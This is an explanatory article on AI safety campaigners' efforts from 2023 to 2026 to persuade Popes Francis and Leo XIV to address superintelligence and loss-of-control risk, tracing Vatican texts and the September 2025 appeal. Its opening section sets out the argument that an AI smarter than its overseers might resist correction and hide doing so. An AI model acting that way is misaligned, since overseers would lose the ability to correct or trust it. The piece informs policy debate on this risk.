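# Efforts by AI safety advocates and technologists to move the papacy on superintelligence risk

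## What advocates wanted from the pope, and how the Vatican forms a position

Between 2023 and 2026, a few AI safety campaigners, scientists and company founders tried to persuade two popes that advanced artificial intelligence might escape human control. They approached Francis, who died in April 2025, and then Leo XIV, elected that May. They spoke at Vatican conferences, passed a letter to a papal secretary, drafted an appeal and won signatures from people who advise the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, which conducts diplomacy in its own name. In October 2026, one campaign group co-hosted an event with a Vatican academy.

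Another papal speech on AI would not show that lobbying by so small a group had worked, because both popes talked about AI without prompting. Robert Hart of The Verge, in *The race to AGI-pill the pope* (2025), noted that Leo raised the subject several times in the first days of his papacy, including in his first formal addresses to the cardinals and the media. Better evidence would be a pope making a specific point that he had not made before and that campaigners had recognisably asked for. It also helps to know what observers expected beforehand. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* reported that people expected a coming papal document to focus on child safety, lost jobs and damaged relationships, and to leave existential risk aside.

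### The terms in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all kinds of thinking work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives a similar definition. Other writers define AGI much more loosely. The journalist Justin McLellan, covering a Vatican conference, explained it as AI that surpasses human abilities "across many tasks", which existing systems already do. Anyone who asks a pope to talk about AGI is therefore asking him to use a contested term. As Hart pointed out, AGI may be here already, arrive soon or never arrive, depending on the definition.

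Superintelligence means AI that would outperform all humans, even the best experts in their own fields, at most or all cognitive tasks.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control even though no system resists them. The campaigners mostly feared the active form. Church writers have often had the passive one in mind, so a papal statement about "losing control" is not necessarily a concession to the campaigners.

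Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also covers permanent ruin short of extinction.

The argument behind the fear is that developers cannot fully check whether a system has learned the goal they trained it towards, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and has more resources. A system that is smarter than its overseers might therefore resist correction and hide that it is doing so, and people could lose the resulting conflict and all die.

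Experts disagree about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues write that some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the risk "weakly plausible" on the experimental evidence. This rating describes the strength of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial test settings, rather than the probability of losing control. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier and are no longer among the most advanced. The study also notes that the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, the European Union's guide for developers, already lists loss of control among four systemic risks that they must assess. The campaigners therefore brought the Vatican a concern that regulators had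 begun to take seriously but on which experts had not reached a consensus.

### Who speaks for the Church on AI

The pope has the final say. Under him, the departments of the Holy See, called dicasteries, do the work, each led by a prefect. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith is responsible for Church teaching, and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development handles social questions such as poverty, migration and peace. The dicasteries for Culture and Education and for Communication also deal with AI. The Secretariat of State conducts diplomacy and would handle any treaty.

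The pontifical academies are bodies of scholars attached to the Holy See that advise and convene but do not define Church teaching. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences draws on working scientists, Catholic or not, and the Pontifical Academy for Life deals mainly with medicine, bioethics and technology. The anthropologist Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, discussed what it is like to advise a pope in Science Friday's *Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026). The academies are the easiest way for outsiders to get a hearing in the Vatican, though an invitation does not commit the Holy See to anything. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, spoke at the headquarters of the Academy of Sciences in October 2024. Two years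 later the Academy for Life organised a dialogue with FLI, as Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* (2026) reported.

The newest body is the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) records that Leo approved it at an audience on 3 May 2026, and the Holy See published the decision on 16 May. The four dicasteries and three academies named above each appoint one representative, and any change to this membership needs the pope's approval. The commission's legal basis is an article of the Holy See's constitution on matters that concern several departments and require "mutual and frequent consultation", as quoted in Detroit Catholic's *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI*. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates the commission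 for a first, renewable year. Cardinal Michael Czerny, the dicastery's prefect at the time, led the commission from the start and continued to lead it after stepping down as prefect. The Secretariat of State takes part only as an observer, as do the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which runs Vatican City, according to the dicastery's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

The commission has less power than its name suggests. Under its founding text, the coordinating department is responsible for helping members work together and share information, including on the Holy See's own use of AI. At the first meeting, on 17 June 2026, members discussed mapping existing initiatives and writing guidelines for the use of AI inside the Holy See, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*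 (2026). Leo had already signed his encyclical on AI, so the commission as a body played no part in it.

It is hard to trace how an outsider's argument gets from these bodies into a papal text. Hart wrote that the Vatican usually consults outside experts at length before it starts to form a view on a new technology. Leo said that he had listened to many kinds of people before writing the encyclical, including engineers and scientists, politicians, teachers and parents. But John-Clark Levin, a researcher who lobbied in Rome during 2025, told Hart that months into the new papacy he still could not work out whom Leo trusted most on AI.

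### How much weight each text carries

Popes communicate in many forms, and Catholics do not owe all of them the same deference. The Second Vatican Council, in its 1964 constitution on the Church, *Lumen Gentium*, named three signs of how firmly a pope means something: the kind of document, how often he repeats the point, and his manner of speaking. The Church publishes no single ranking of every form, but the rough order of the five that matter for AI is clear enough.

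The top-ranking document is the encyclical, a papal letter once meant for bishops and now often addressed to everyone. Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist who teaches in Rome, told Hart it is "one of the chief means of teaching on contemporary issues". Leo's first, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026 and presented ten days later, is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) called its contents "authoritative teaching".

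A doctrinal note comes next. Departments of the Holy See write it and the pope approves it, so it carries his authority indirectly. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture issued in January 2025 under Francis, compares artificial intelligence with human intelligence.

A message is a written text that the pope signs for an occasion. Some are short greetings, such as the one Leo XIV (2025) sent on 17 June to a gathering on AI, which expressed hope that participants would consider how young people learn from their elders. The annual message for the World Day of Peace carries more weight and is addressed to the whole world. Francis devoted the 2024 message to AI. The relative rank of notes and messages is the least certain part of the ranking, since a major message in the pope's own name may well count for more than a note from a Vatican department.

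Leo gave an address to AI scientists in October 2026, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) covered. Speakers at a papal audience shape the occasion, and a pope tends to speak to the concerns of the people in front of him.

Remarks to reporters come last, and they bind nobody. On 28 September 2026, flying home from France, Leo said that fears of AI going rogue were not "fake news". Nicole Winfield's Associated Press article, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), shows that he was answering a question about catastrophic risk, so a journalist had chosen the subject. Such remarks may still reveal more of what a pope personally thinks than a long document that many people worked on, which can make them better evidence of whether someone persuaded him. Anyone who claims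 that the campaign succeeded has to specify whether they mean that it persuaded the pope or that it secured an authoritative statement.

The rank of a document or its signatory matters most when someone claims that "the Vatican" has taken a view. Transformer, looking for hints of what the encyclical would contain, pointed readers to *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued, and to a public call for banning superintelligence signed by Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI. Benanti's signature was personal and does not bind the Holy See. A Vatican venue can also be mistaken for Vatican endorsement. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, has "Vatican" on its title page and quotes Leo in its preamble, but it was adopted by participants in a meeting held on Vatican property.

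### Five requests, from mildest to strongest

The advocates never agreed on one demand. Their requests fall into five steps, and each commits a pope to more than the one before.

1. Name AGI as possible. Levin wanted the Vatican to accept that AGI could exist and might come soon, and to treat it as a subject of its own. In a narrow sense *Antiqua et Nova* had already gone some way. A passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls AGI "a hypothetical form of AI" that would match or surpass human intelligence. But the drafters mention it as an enthusiasm "within some circles of scientists and futurists" and do not discuss how likely it is. In the same paragraph they worry that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines, which is the passive kind of loss. To meet Levin's request a pope would have to treat AGI as a real prospect in his own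 voice.

2. Hold a scientific consultation. Levin also asked for a formal inquiry into AGI specifically, with experts from around the world, probably under the Academy of Sciences or the Academy of Social Sciences. He told Hart that his group was not "trying to suggest theological innovations". This request calls for an act, so a papal text could meet it only by announcing one. The Inter-Dicasterial Commission does not qualify, since its remit is AI in general and its work is largely coordination.

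3. Call for a pause. At the October 2024 conference Tegmark argued that the Church must advocate pausing further work on both AGI and superintelligence, at least until someone works out how to control them, McLellan reported. A slowdown is a weaker relative of this request, because development continues at a lower speed. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asked governments, companies and international organisations to make a "coordinated slowdown" possible, and also asked that no government permit fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and, if needed, halt it.

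4. Back a prohibition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered on 22 October, the signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could do the work safely and keep the result under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". They did not address the pope. A different group had put almost the same clause to him by name some weeks earlier, in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, with "clear and broad public consent" as the second condition. Both bans are provisional on paper. Neither group said who would decide that the conditions had been met, so either ban could last indefinitely.

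5. Back a treaty with an enforcement body. The same appeal, which also circulated as *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) with the date 12 September, asked for a binding international treaty and an independent oversight institution "with enforcement powers". This is the strongest request because states would give up some freedom of action and somebody could act against a breach. A pope could do more here than applaud. The Holy See joins treaties in its own right, and in 2017 it ratified the one that prohibits nuclear weapons.

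The requests differ in scope as well as strength. Tegmark's pause would stop work on AGI, while the prohibition covers only superintelligence, so a pope could endorse the prohibition without calling for a halt to AGI work. The treaty in the September appeal would cover many red lines, including life-and-death decisions by machines, mass surveillance and legal personhood for AI. A pope could meet part of that request by backing a binding treaty out of concern about autonomous weapons, without accepting any claim about superintelligence. Francis called for a binding treaty on AI well before the appeal, in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. General calls for regulation, ethical design or human dignity, however strongly worded, meet none of the five requests.

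## Early requests and papal statements under Francis, 2023 to early 2025

Technology companies had been discussing AI with the Vatican for years before safety campaigners took an interest in the pope. Catholic Online dates the Vatican's high-level talks with scientists and executives to 2016, and Francis received leaders from IBM, Microsoft and Cisco in Rome. There is little evidence that anyone pressed him about the risk of extinction. His statements are mainly useful as a baseline for how far a pope would go on human control of AI before the campaign aimed at Leo XIV began.

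### The Rome Call

The executives Francis met had all signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles from the Pontifical Academy for Life. The academy first signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, according to the Rome Call's *The call*. The signatories committed to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

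The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) does not mention loss of control, AGI or extinction. The nearest passage is a hope that people will be "supported rather than gradually replaced" by machines that behave like rational actors. The concern there is displacement, above all at work, and the document's example of a high-risk technology is facial recognition. Its principle of responsibility requires that somebody always answer for what a machine does, which assumes that somebody is in charge of it. The one-line principle of reliability could in theory cover a system that stops obeying its operators, but nothing suggests that the signatories had this in mind.

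The Call continued to gather support. The Vatican (2024) announced that 16 religious leaders would sign it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Francis sent the gathering a greeting, which the academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, read aloud (Francis, 2024, *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*).

### Public warnings in 2023

The fear of uncontrolled AI reached a wide public in 2023 through two short texts, neither of them addressed to the pope. One was an open letter from FLI calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, which had some 33,000 signatures by August, according to Fortune (2023). The other was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that its signatories, who included AI researchers and executives, ranked the risk of extinction from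 AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Francis's own warning about AI that August concerned justice, peace and the dignity of individuals and had little in common with the FLI letter, although Fortune wrote that he had joined "the clamor of caution" from the industry.

The only clear request on record is the one Tegmark made to a conference in October 2024. No letter to Francis about extinction risk has come to light for 2023 or 2024, nor has any meeting with him on the subject, though unrecorded private conversations may have taken place.

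### The peace message of December 2023

Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, wrote that scientific and technical advances give people "unprecedented control over reality" and so place in their hands a vast array of options, some of which may "pose a risk to our survival". He was describing such advances in general, and cited *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Fox News covered the message in December 2023 under a headline that applied the words about survival to AI (Nerozzi, 2023, *Pope Francis warns AI exploited by 'technocratic systems' could 'pose a risk'*). Francis's sentence warned of people having too much power, which differs from the campaigners' fear that people would have too little.

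Francis returned to the subject of control later in the message. He wrote that when we try to overcome every limit through technology, we "risk losing control over ourselves" and may fall into a "technological dictatorship". This was a warning about pride and self-mastery, and he was fairly calm about the machines themselves. He called AI systems "fragmentary" because they imitate only some functions of human intelligence. He also expected humans to go on determining the purpose of what machines do, however efficient the machines became, an expectation that campaigners dispute.

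Francis was bolder on law, urging a binding treaty and asking international organisations to coordinate the "application and enforcement" of agreements on AI. He thus raised enforcement almost two years before the September 2025 appeal. He also asked for new or stronger bodies to examine ethical problems, because he did not think it enough to presume that developers would act responsibly. His reasons were discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and war. He also called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapons.

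The message surprised some people in the safety movement. *Pope Francis shares thoughts on responsible AI development* (corruptedCatapillar, 2023) linked to it on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about extinction from AI. One reader asked how the message had come about, and guessed that nobody from the forum's own circle had tried to influence the pope. A Catholic reader answered that popes have advisers and that the Church had always been wary of new technologies being misused. The same reader thought that Catholics mostly doubted that AGI was possible, for philosophical and theological reasons, but would be "natural allies" for a pause. These few anonymous comments are consistent with the rest of the record, but they cannot establish that no lobbying took place.

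### The G7 address of June 2024

On 14 June 2024 Francis addressed the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in southern Italy. He read only part of his text aloud because of time limits, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, but all of it went into the official record. The full text is in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

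Francis's central demand was for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs". He argued that machines choose among options using fixed criteria or statistics, while people decide, which takes wisdom and a sense of what is at stake for others. He gave the example of software that helps judges predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, where the prediction may in practice determine the prisoner's future. He wrote that humanity would have no hope if people were made to depend on the choices of machines. This is the passive kind of loss of control, in which people give decisions away. He also went further on weapons than he had in December and asked for a ban: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

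In a passage that sounds more like the campaigners, Francis wrote that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control" of its users or its programmers, especially since programs would probably soon be able to communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. This is the closest he came, in his own name, to the idea of AI escaping human control.

However, he concluded from it only that tools have always shaped the lives of the people who make them and that complex tools will do so even more, an insight he credited to the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and John Culkin. He had started from the view that AI is "above all else a tool", with benefits and harms that depend on its use, and he did not discuss systems that resist correction. Elsewhere in the address he wrote that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds,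 a view that gives little reason to fear a machine that can outthink its makers.

Francis looked to politics and the Rome Call for remedies. He praised the Call for its "algor-ethics", his word for the ethical moderation of algorithms. In his notes, he traces the idea to a speech he gave in November 2019, three months before the companies signed the Call, so it did not come from them.

### Tegmark's request in October 2024

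AGI had already come up on 23 May 2024, at a conference on technology and human flourishing held at the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Keyun Ruan, the chief information security officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked, "Why do we need AGI?" (McLellan, 2024). In September the academy held its own plenary, with AI as one of several themes. The plenary's programme, *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), included a passage from the G7 address near the front.

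Tegmark spoke in the same building on 24 October 2024, the first day of a two-day conference on ethical AI development. The year is certain because the Catholic News Service report places the G7 speech in June of that year. The event was almost certainly the first Builders AI Forum, since Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum* describes the November 2025 forum as the second, after one at the academy the year before. The forum brings together executives, investors and researchers to support AI products "that serve the Church's mission", and it names the Pontifical Gregorian University, a Jesuit institution, as its host. Tegmark was therefore a guest at an AI builders' meeting that happened to be held in the academy's rooms.

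He wanted the Church to call for a pause on AGI and superintelligence because, he said, "we have no idea how to keep things like that under control". He cited human cloning as evidence that the Church could make a difference. Cloning could have been very lucrative, he argued, but the Church came out against it, and now "it's illegal everywhere".

The comparison has weaknesses. Human cloning is not illegal everywhere, and the United States has no federal law against it. Many scientists and governments had their own reasons for opposing it, so the Church's influence is hard to measure. The Church also rejects human cloning as wrong in itself, whereas Tegmark wanted a halt that would end once the technology was safe. A pope could agree to that only by accepting that nobody can yet control such systems, a technical judgement on which experts are divided. The example does support the more modest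 point that commercial promise does not make a technology unstoppable.

No one else Catholic News Service quoted from the conference took up the subject. Taylor Black, a director of AI at Microsoft, said that few people in his industry thought about the human person as a whole, and he saw this as a "fantastic opportunity" for the Church. Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference worried about workers who lose their jobs with nothing to fall back on, though he also thought AI could help teach the faith. A Dominican priest who chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation wanted the Church to bring virtue ethics, the study of good character, into technology companies. He complained that the industry pursued long-term gains and ignored immediate harm. All of them assumed that development would continue and discussed how to make it more humane.

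There is no public sign that Francis responded to Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute reported that Tegmark was back at the Vatican in September 2025 for the gathering that produced the appeal to Leo.

### AGI and existential risk in *Antiqua et Nova*

Francis approved the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) on 14 January 2025, less than twelve weeks after Tegmark's speech. Work on the note had already begun before the speech, since an endnote cites a web page that the drafters consulted three days earlier, on 21 October 2024. They might still have added something after the speech, but the note does not mention a pause.

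Four passages bear on the campaigners' concerns.

| Paragraph | Subject | Who holds the worry | The drafters' own position | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | AGI and superintelligence might "eclipse the human person" | Unnamed "others" | Reported without endorsement | AI in general |
| 45 | Control over AI may diminish as systems learn independently | The drafters | Endorsed as a possibility | AI in general |
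| 101–102 | "Existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity | "Some AI researchers" | "Demands serious attention", but human misuse is more pressing | Weapons |
| 104 | AGI that matches or surpasses people | Nobody; some scientists and futurists are optimistic about it | Hypothetical; the drafters' own worry is idolatry | Religion |

Paragraph 9 of *Antiqua et Nova* defines AGI as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and adds that some people expect it to reach superintelligence. The fear it reports is about human identity, and the passage does not mention AI killing people. An endnote links the debate to transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the body's limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change people until they are no longer truly human. *Antiqua et Nova* rejects both views because they treat the body as an obstacle.

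In the next endnote, the drafters explained why AGI did not much impress them. Even if a future system appeared truly intelligent, they wrote, it would "remain functional in nature", because human intelligence belongs to the whole person and cannot be reduced to performing tasks. The Catholic reader on LessWrong had predicted this kind of objection. It does not answer the campaigners, because they define superintelligence by performance, and a machine with no real understanding could still beat people at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. A Catholic can accept all of the note's teaching about the mind and still think such a machine might kill everyone.

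Campaigners could most fairly quote paragraph 45 of the note. The drafters wrote in their own voice that as AI models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". They asked how people could make sure that such systems work "for the good of people and not against them". This is close to what researchers call the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Since Francis approved the note, the paragraph is probably the most authoritative statement from his papacy that control over AI could weaken. But the drafters also assumed that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", which many safety researchers doubt. The remedies that follow are ordinary, such as trustworthy algorithms, transparency and legal accountability.

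Antiqua et Nova uses the term "existential risk" only in its part on warfare. It introduces the term through autonomous weapons, saying it is "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It then attributes to some AI researchers the concern that "such technology" could threaten the survival of entire regions or of humanity. This changes the researchers' argument in two ways. Most people who warn of extinction from AI do not think the danger depends on anyone building the system as a weapon, and the destruction of a region would not normally count as existential.

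*Antiqua et nova* treated the danger as serious. It tied the danger to an older worry about technologies that let war kill civilians in great numbers, and repeated the Second Vatican Council's call to judge war with "an entirely new attitude". The next paragraph, though, ranked such "theoretical risks" below the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions. The document then called for a clear stand against all uses of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". Read broadly, the phrase could cover uncontrollable superintelligence, but the application the document singled out was military.

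Paragraph 104, which contains the lines about AGI as a futurist's hope and about people ceding control of resources to machines, is in the part on humanity's relationship with God. It leads into a warning that people may treat AI as a substitute for God and end up enslaved to their own work. The document adds that people would really be worshipping humanity itself.

### Davos and Paris, early 2025

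On the day he approved the note, Francis also signed a message to the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, Francis (2025) repeated almost word for word the note's statement that AI makes certain choices autonomously and gives answers its programmers did not foresee, which raises questions about "human safety". He did not elaborate. He asked governments and businesses to judge each application of AI in its context and to respond as its effects became clearer. That is a sensible way to handle a chatbot or a hiring tool, but the campaigners would have disagreed with him most on this point, since they believe that if people lose control of a superintelligence, they will have no later chance to respond.

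His message to the AI Action Summit in Paris followed on 6 February. In *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France*, Francis (2025) recalled his appeal to the G7 for human control and wrote that without it AI could threaten human dignity. He did not mention AGI or humanity's survival. Catastrophic risks had been high on the agenda at the first summit in the series, a 2023 meeting on AI safety in Britain. Francis hoped that future summits would examine AI's effects on human relationships, information and education more closely.

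## The appeal to Leo XIV drafted at the Vatican in September 2025

Leo XIV had been pope for four months when a group of scientists, entrepreneurs and activists sent him an appeal that called for, among other things, a ban on developing superintelligence. Tegmark was in the group but did not start the project. According to Riccardo Luna, the Italian journalist who coordinated the work, the Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body named after Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity, launched it after Leo's election. Another drafter, the lawyer Ernesto Belisario, relayed Luna's account and gave his own in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025).

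Luna said the process took 100 days, which would put its start in early June, and that it followed Leo's announcement of an encyclical on AI. But Leo may not have announced one even by the day the appeal came out, since Tegmark still said that day that he would be "delighted" if the pope wrote one, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025).

### From online meetings to the drafting table

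The foundation wanted a text for the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, held in Rome on 12 and 13 September. Religion News Service counted 15 roundtables on the Friday, on subjects from agriculture to sport, with one on AI. According to Belisario, the group's task was to reflect on "AI and fraternity" and on what it means to remain human, so the members themselves introduced the subject of superintelligence.

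Luna tried to balance the invitations by gender, region and discipline. The investor Cornelius Boersch joined on a friend's recommendation. In *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, he recalled regular online meetings over several months. He had expected to talk mostly about medicine, productivity and education, but the scientists kept returning to the risks, including long-term control of very advanced systems and "even the existential threat" to humanity.

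On 11 September, fifteen of the drafters met in the rooms of the Fabric of Saint Peter, the office that looks after the basilica. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate in physics, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari followed online. Belisario wrote in LeggeZero that the drafters worked line by line, cutting adjectives, arguing over commas and debating what new terms meant, in discussions that were "at times heated". His only example of a debated term was "superintelligence", and he did not record who took which side.

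*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* lists eighteen drafters, with Luna as coordinator and Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Vatican on AI, as scientific coordinator. The eighteenth drafter listed is the musician will.i.am, whom Belisario counted among the people who backed the text after publication.

Four of the drafters were already prominent in the debate about advanced AI: Hinton, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio set out their case the next day at the AI roundtable, held behind closed doors in the former stables of Palazzo Altieri in central Rome. Creatori di Futuro's eyewitness report, *Il monito di Yoshua Bengio, tra i padri dell’intelligenza artificiale*, describes how he told an audience of technology journalists that neither companies nor universities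 know how to build AI whose goals reliably match ours. He asked the journalists whether they would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. When he proposed managing AI as a global public good, somebody in the room muttered "illusions", and Bengio conceded that nothing of the kind was happening. He thought it would take strong moral leadership, and looked to religious leaders for some of it.

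Other drafters were more worried about what companies and governments already do with AI. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who runs the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, studies how AI systems discriminate against minorities and other vulnerable people. In Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she spoke of "big tech and government use of AI and infrastructure to power genocide" and of mass surveillance. The Nigerian activist Nnenna Nwakanma campaigns for digital rights and an open internet, and the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez leads a foundation that works against inequality. Several drafters came from business, including Boersch and Marco Trombetti, who runs a translation company.

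### What they wrote

*Fraternity in the age of AI* is addressed to Leo, "all Global Leaders" and "all People of Good Will", a phrase popes also use in encyclicals. Eleven principles follow a short preamble. The preamble defines superintelligence as "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence", where "agentic" means able to act on their own to reach a goal. It attributes the term to "many in the AI research community" without adopting it outright.

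This definition is much looser than the usual one. The drafters did not say which abilities count, or whether a system must beat an average person or the best expert. "Potential" makes it vaguer still. The ban could be read to cover systems that companies were already building, or only something nobody had yet built. A group that had argued over the word may have found this vagueness useful, but no one could enforce a treaty based on such a vague definition.

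The ban on superintelligence is one sentence in the second principle, which is headed "AI must be used as a tool, not an authority". The drafters began from the premise that AI must stay under human control. They called it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to over-delegate decisions, and wanted the law to prohibit both. They concluded that superintelligence should therefore be banned until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public had clearly consented.

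Putting the ban under the heading of control made it easier for doubters to sign, because someone who thought superintelligence impossible gave up little by agreeing to forbid it. The scientific condition for lifting the ban, that development "will be done safely", requires confidence in what developers would do, including careless ones. *Our global appeal*, a reworded copy of the text, uses "can" instead of "will", so a proof that a safe method exists might be enough to lift the ban.

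The drafters also ruled out legal personhood or "rights" for AI. They wanted AI systems to remain "legal objects, never subjects", with liability resting on developers, vendors, users, governments and others. Belisario explained in LeggeZero that companies or politicians could otherwise use an AI system to avoid blame. He also feared that an AI's right to be preserved might one day conflict with people's rights. The drafters set no condition for lifting this prohibition, but they made the one on superintelligence provisional. They overstated the law when they wrote that only humans have legal agency. Companies have legal personality too, and the same paragraph of the appeal holds them liable. Leo warned against legal personhood for AI in October 2026.

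The appeal calls for AI to be kept out of all life-and-death decisions, including those in war, policing, border control, healthcare and the courts. This goes further than Francis, who had told the G7 that no machine should choose to take a human life. Belisario took it to mean that an algorithm should not decide a trial or a patient's treatment alone. Boersch summarised the rule as forbidding people to delegate such decisions "entirely" to algorithms, a qualifier that the appeal does not contain. He wrote that defence and security often caused lively debate, that he was probably the most pragmatic person in the room, and that he had reservations about some of the recommendations.

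The appeal mentions the binding treaty and its enforcement body near the end, in a sentence about what upholding its principles would require, but gives no details. Belisario suggested modeling the body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect large AI laboratories. That model falls short of the appeal's wording, because the agency inspects nuclear sites but relies on the UN Security Council to punish states that break the rules.

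The drafters asked little of Leo in particular, and he could have met their request with a speech. In a letter with three sets of addressees, they called on "your leadership" to uphold the principles, and they called for moral leadership in general. They did not ask him to write an encyclical, open an inquiry or have the Holy See sponsor the treaty.

### Present harms and loss of control in one document

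Campaigners against AI's existing harms often complain that talk of superintelligence distracts from those harms and flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. People worried about superintelligence sometimes reply that fixing today's systems will not help if tomorrow's cannot be controlled. The drafters handled this disagreement mostly by including both groups' demands.

The people concerned with present harms had more influence on the opening. The preamble begins with damage that AI "is already causing", such as inequality, concentrated power and harm to the environment, before turning to superintelligence. Most of the eleven principles apply to systems already in use. The drafters also asked scientists, industry and policymakers to listen to data workers, who label and clean the material that AI systems learn from, and to the communities that bear the material burden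 of AI. They included a right "to live free of AI", which Belisario took to mean, among other things, that public services should always offer a human alternative.

In return, these drafters signed a document that treats superintelligence as a serious enough prospect to ban. They also accepted milder language than some of them used elsewhere. The appeal names no company or government and does not mention genocide. It condemns "unwarranted" mass surveillance and "illegal" wars of aggression, so a government could still argue that its own surveillance is warranted or its own war is legal.

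Tegmark and the other scientists worried about advanced AI got a call for a legal prohibition on uncontrollable systems into a text that a papal adviser had helped write. Birhane's signature may have mattered almost as much to them, because it made the ban harder to dismiss as the preoccupation of a small circle. But they gave up two words central to their argument, "extinction" and "existential", which do not appear in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, although Boersch remembered the group discussing that threat. The appeal's list of risks cites the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led. The list runs from lost jobs to "threats to human welfare" but omits loss of control, which that report includes. The appeal mentions "catastrophic effects" once and gives deception, delusion, addiction and loss of autonomy as examples.

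The appeal therefore states that superintelligence should not be built yet, but does not explain why anyone thinks it might kill people. Belisario called the appeal "neither apocalyptic nor blindly optimistic". On the day of the drafting, Guido Reichstadter was on the ninth day of a hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of the AI company Anthropic, demanding a global moratorium on AI development. The drafters did not know about him at the time. Belisario thought such protesters were also needed, to awaken the consciences of chief executives.

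The text was also broad enough that people could take different things from it. Boersch's summary covers dignity, oversight and sharing the benefits, but omits the ban on superintelligence. He came away less worried about AI itself than about people and states using it recklessly, which is roughly how *Antiqua et Nova* had ranked the dangers. Even *AI at the Vatican*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation with the most interest in the ban, described the appeal by its lines on human dignity and on AI as a tool. It mentioned superintelligence only in a quotation from Tegmark, who complained that a new pasta dish has to meet safety requirements that a superintelligence does not. If the drafters themselves selected so freely, a pope could also endorse most of the appeal without mentioning the ban, which mattered most to Tegmark.

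### Whether Leo received it and answered

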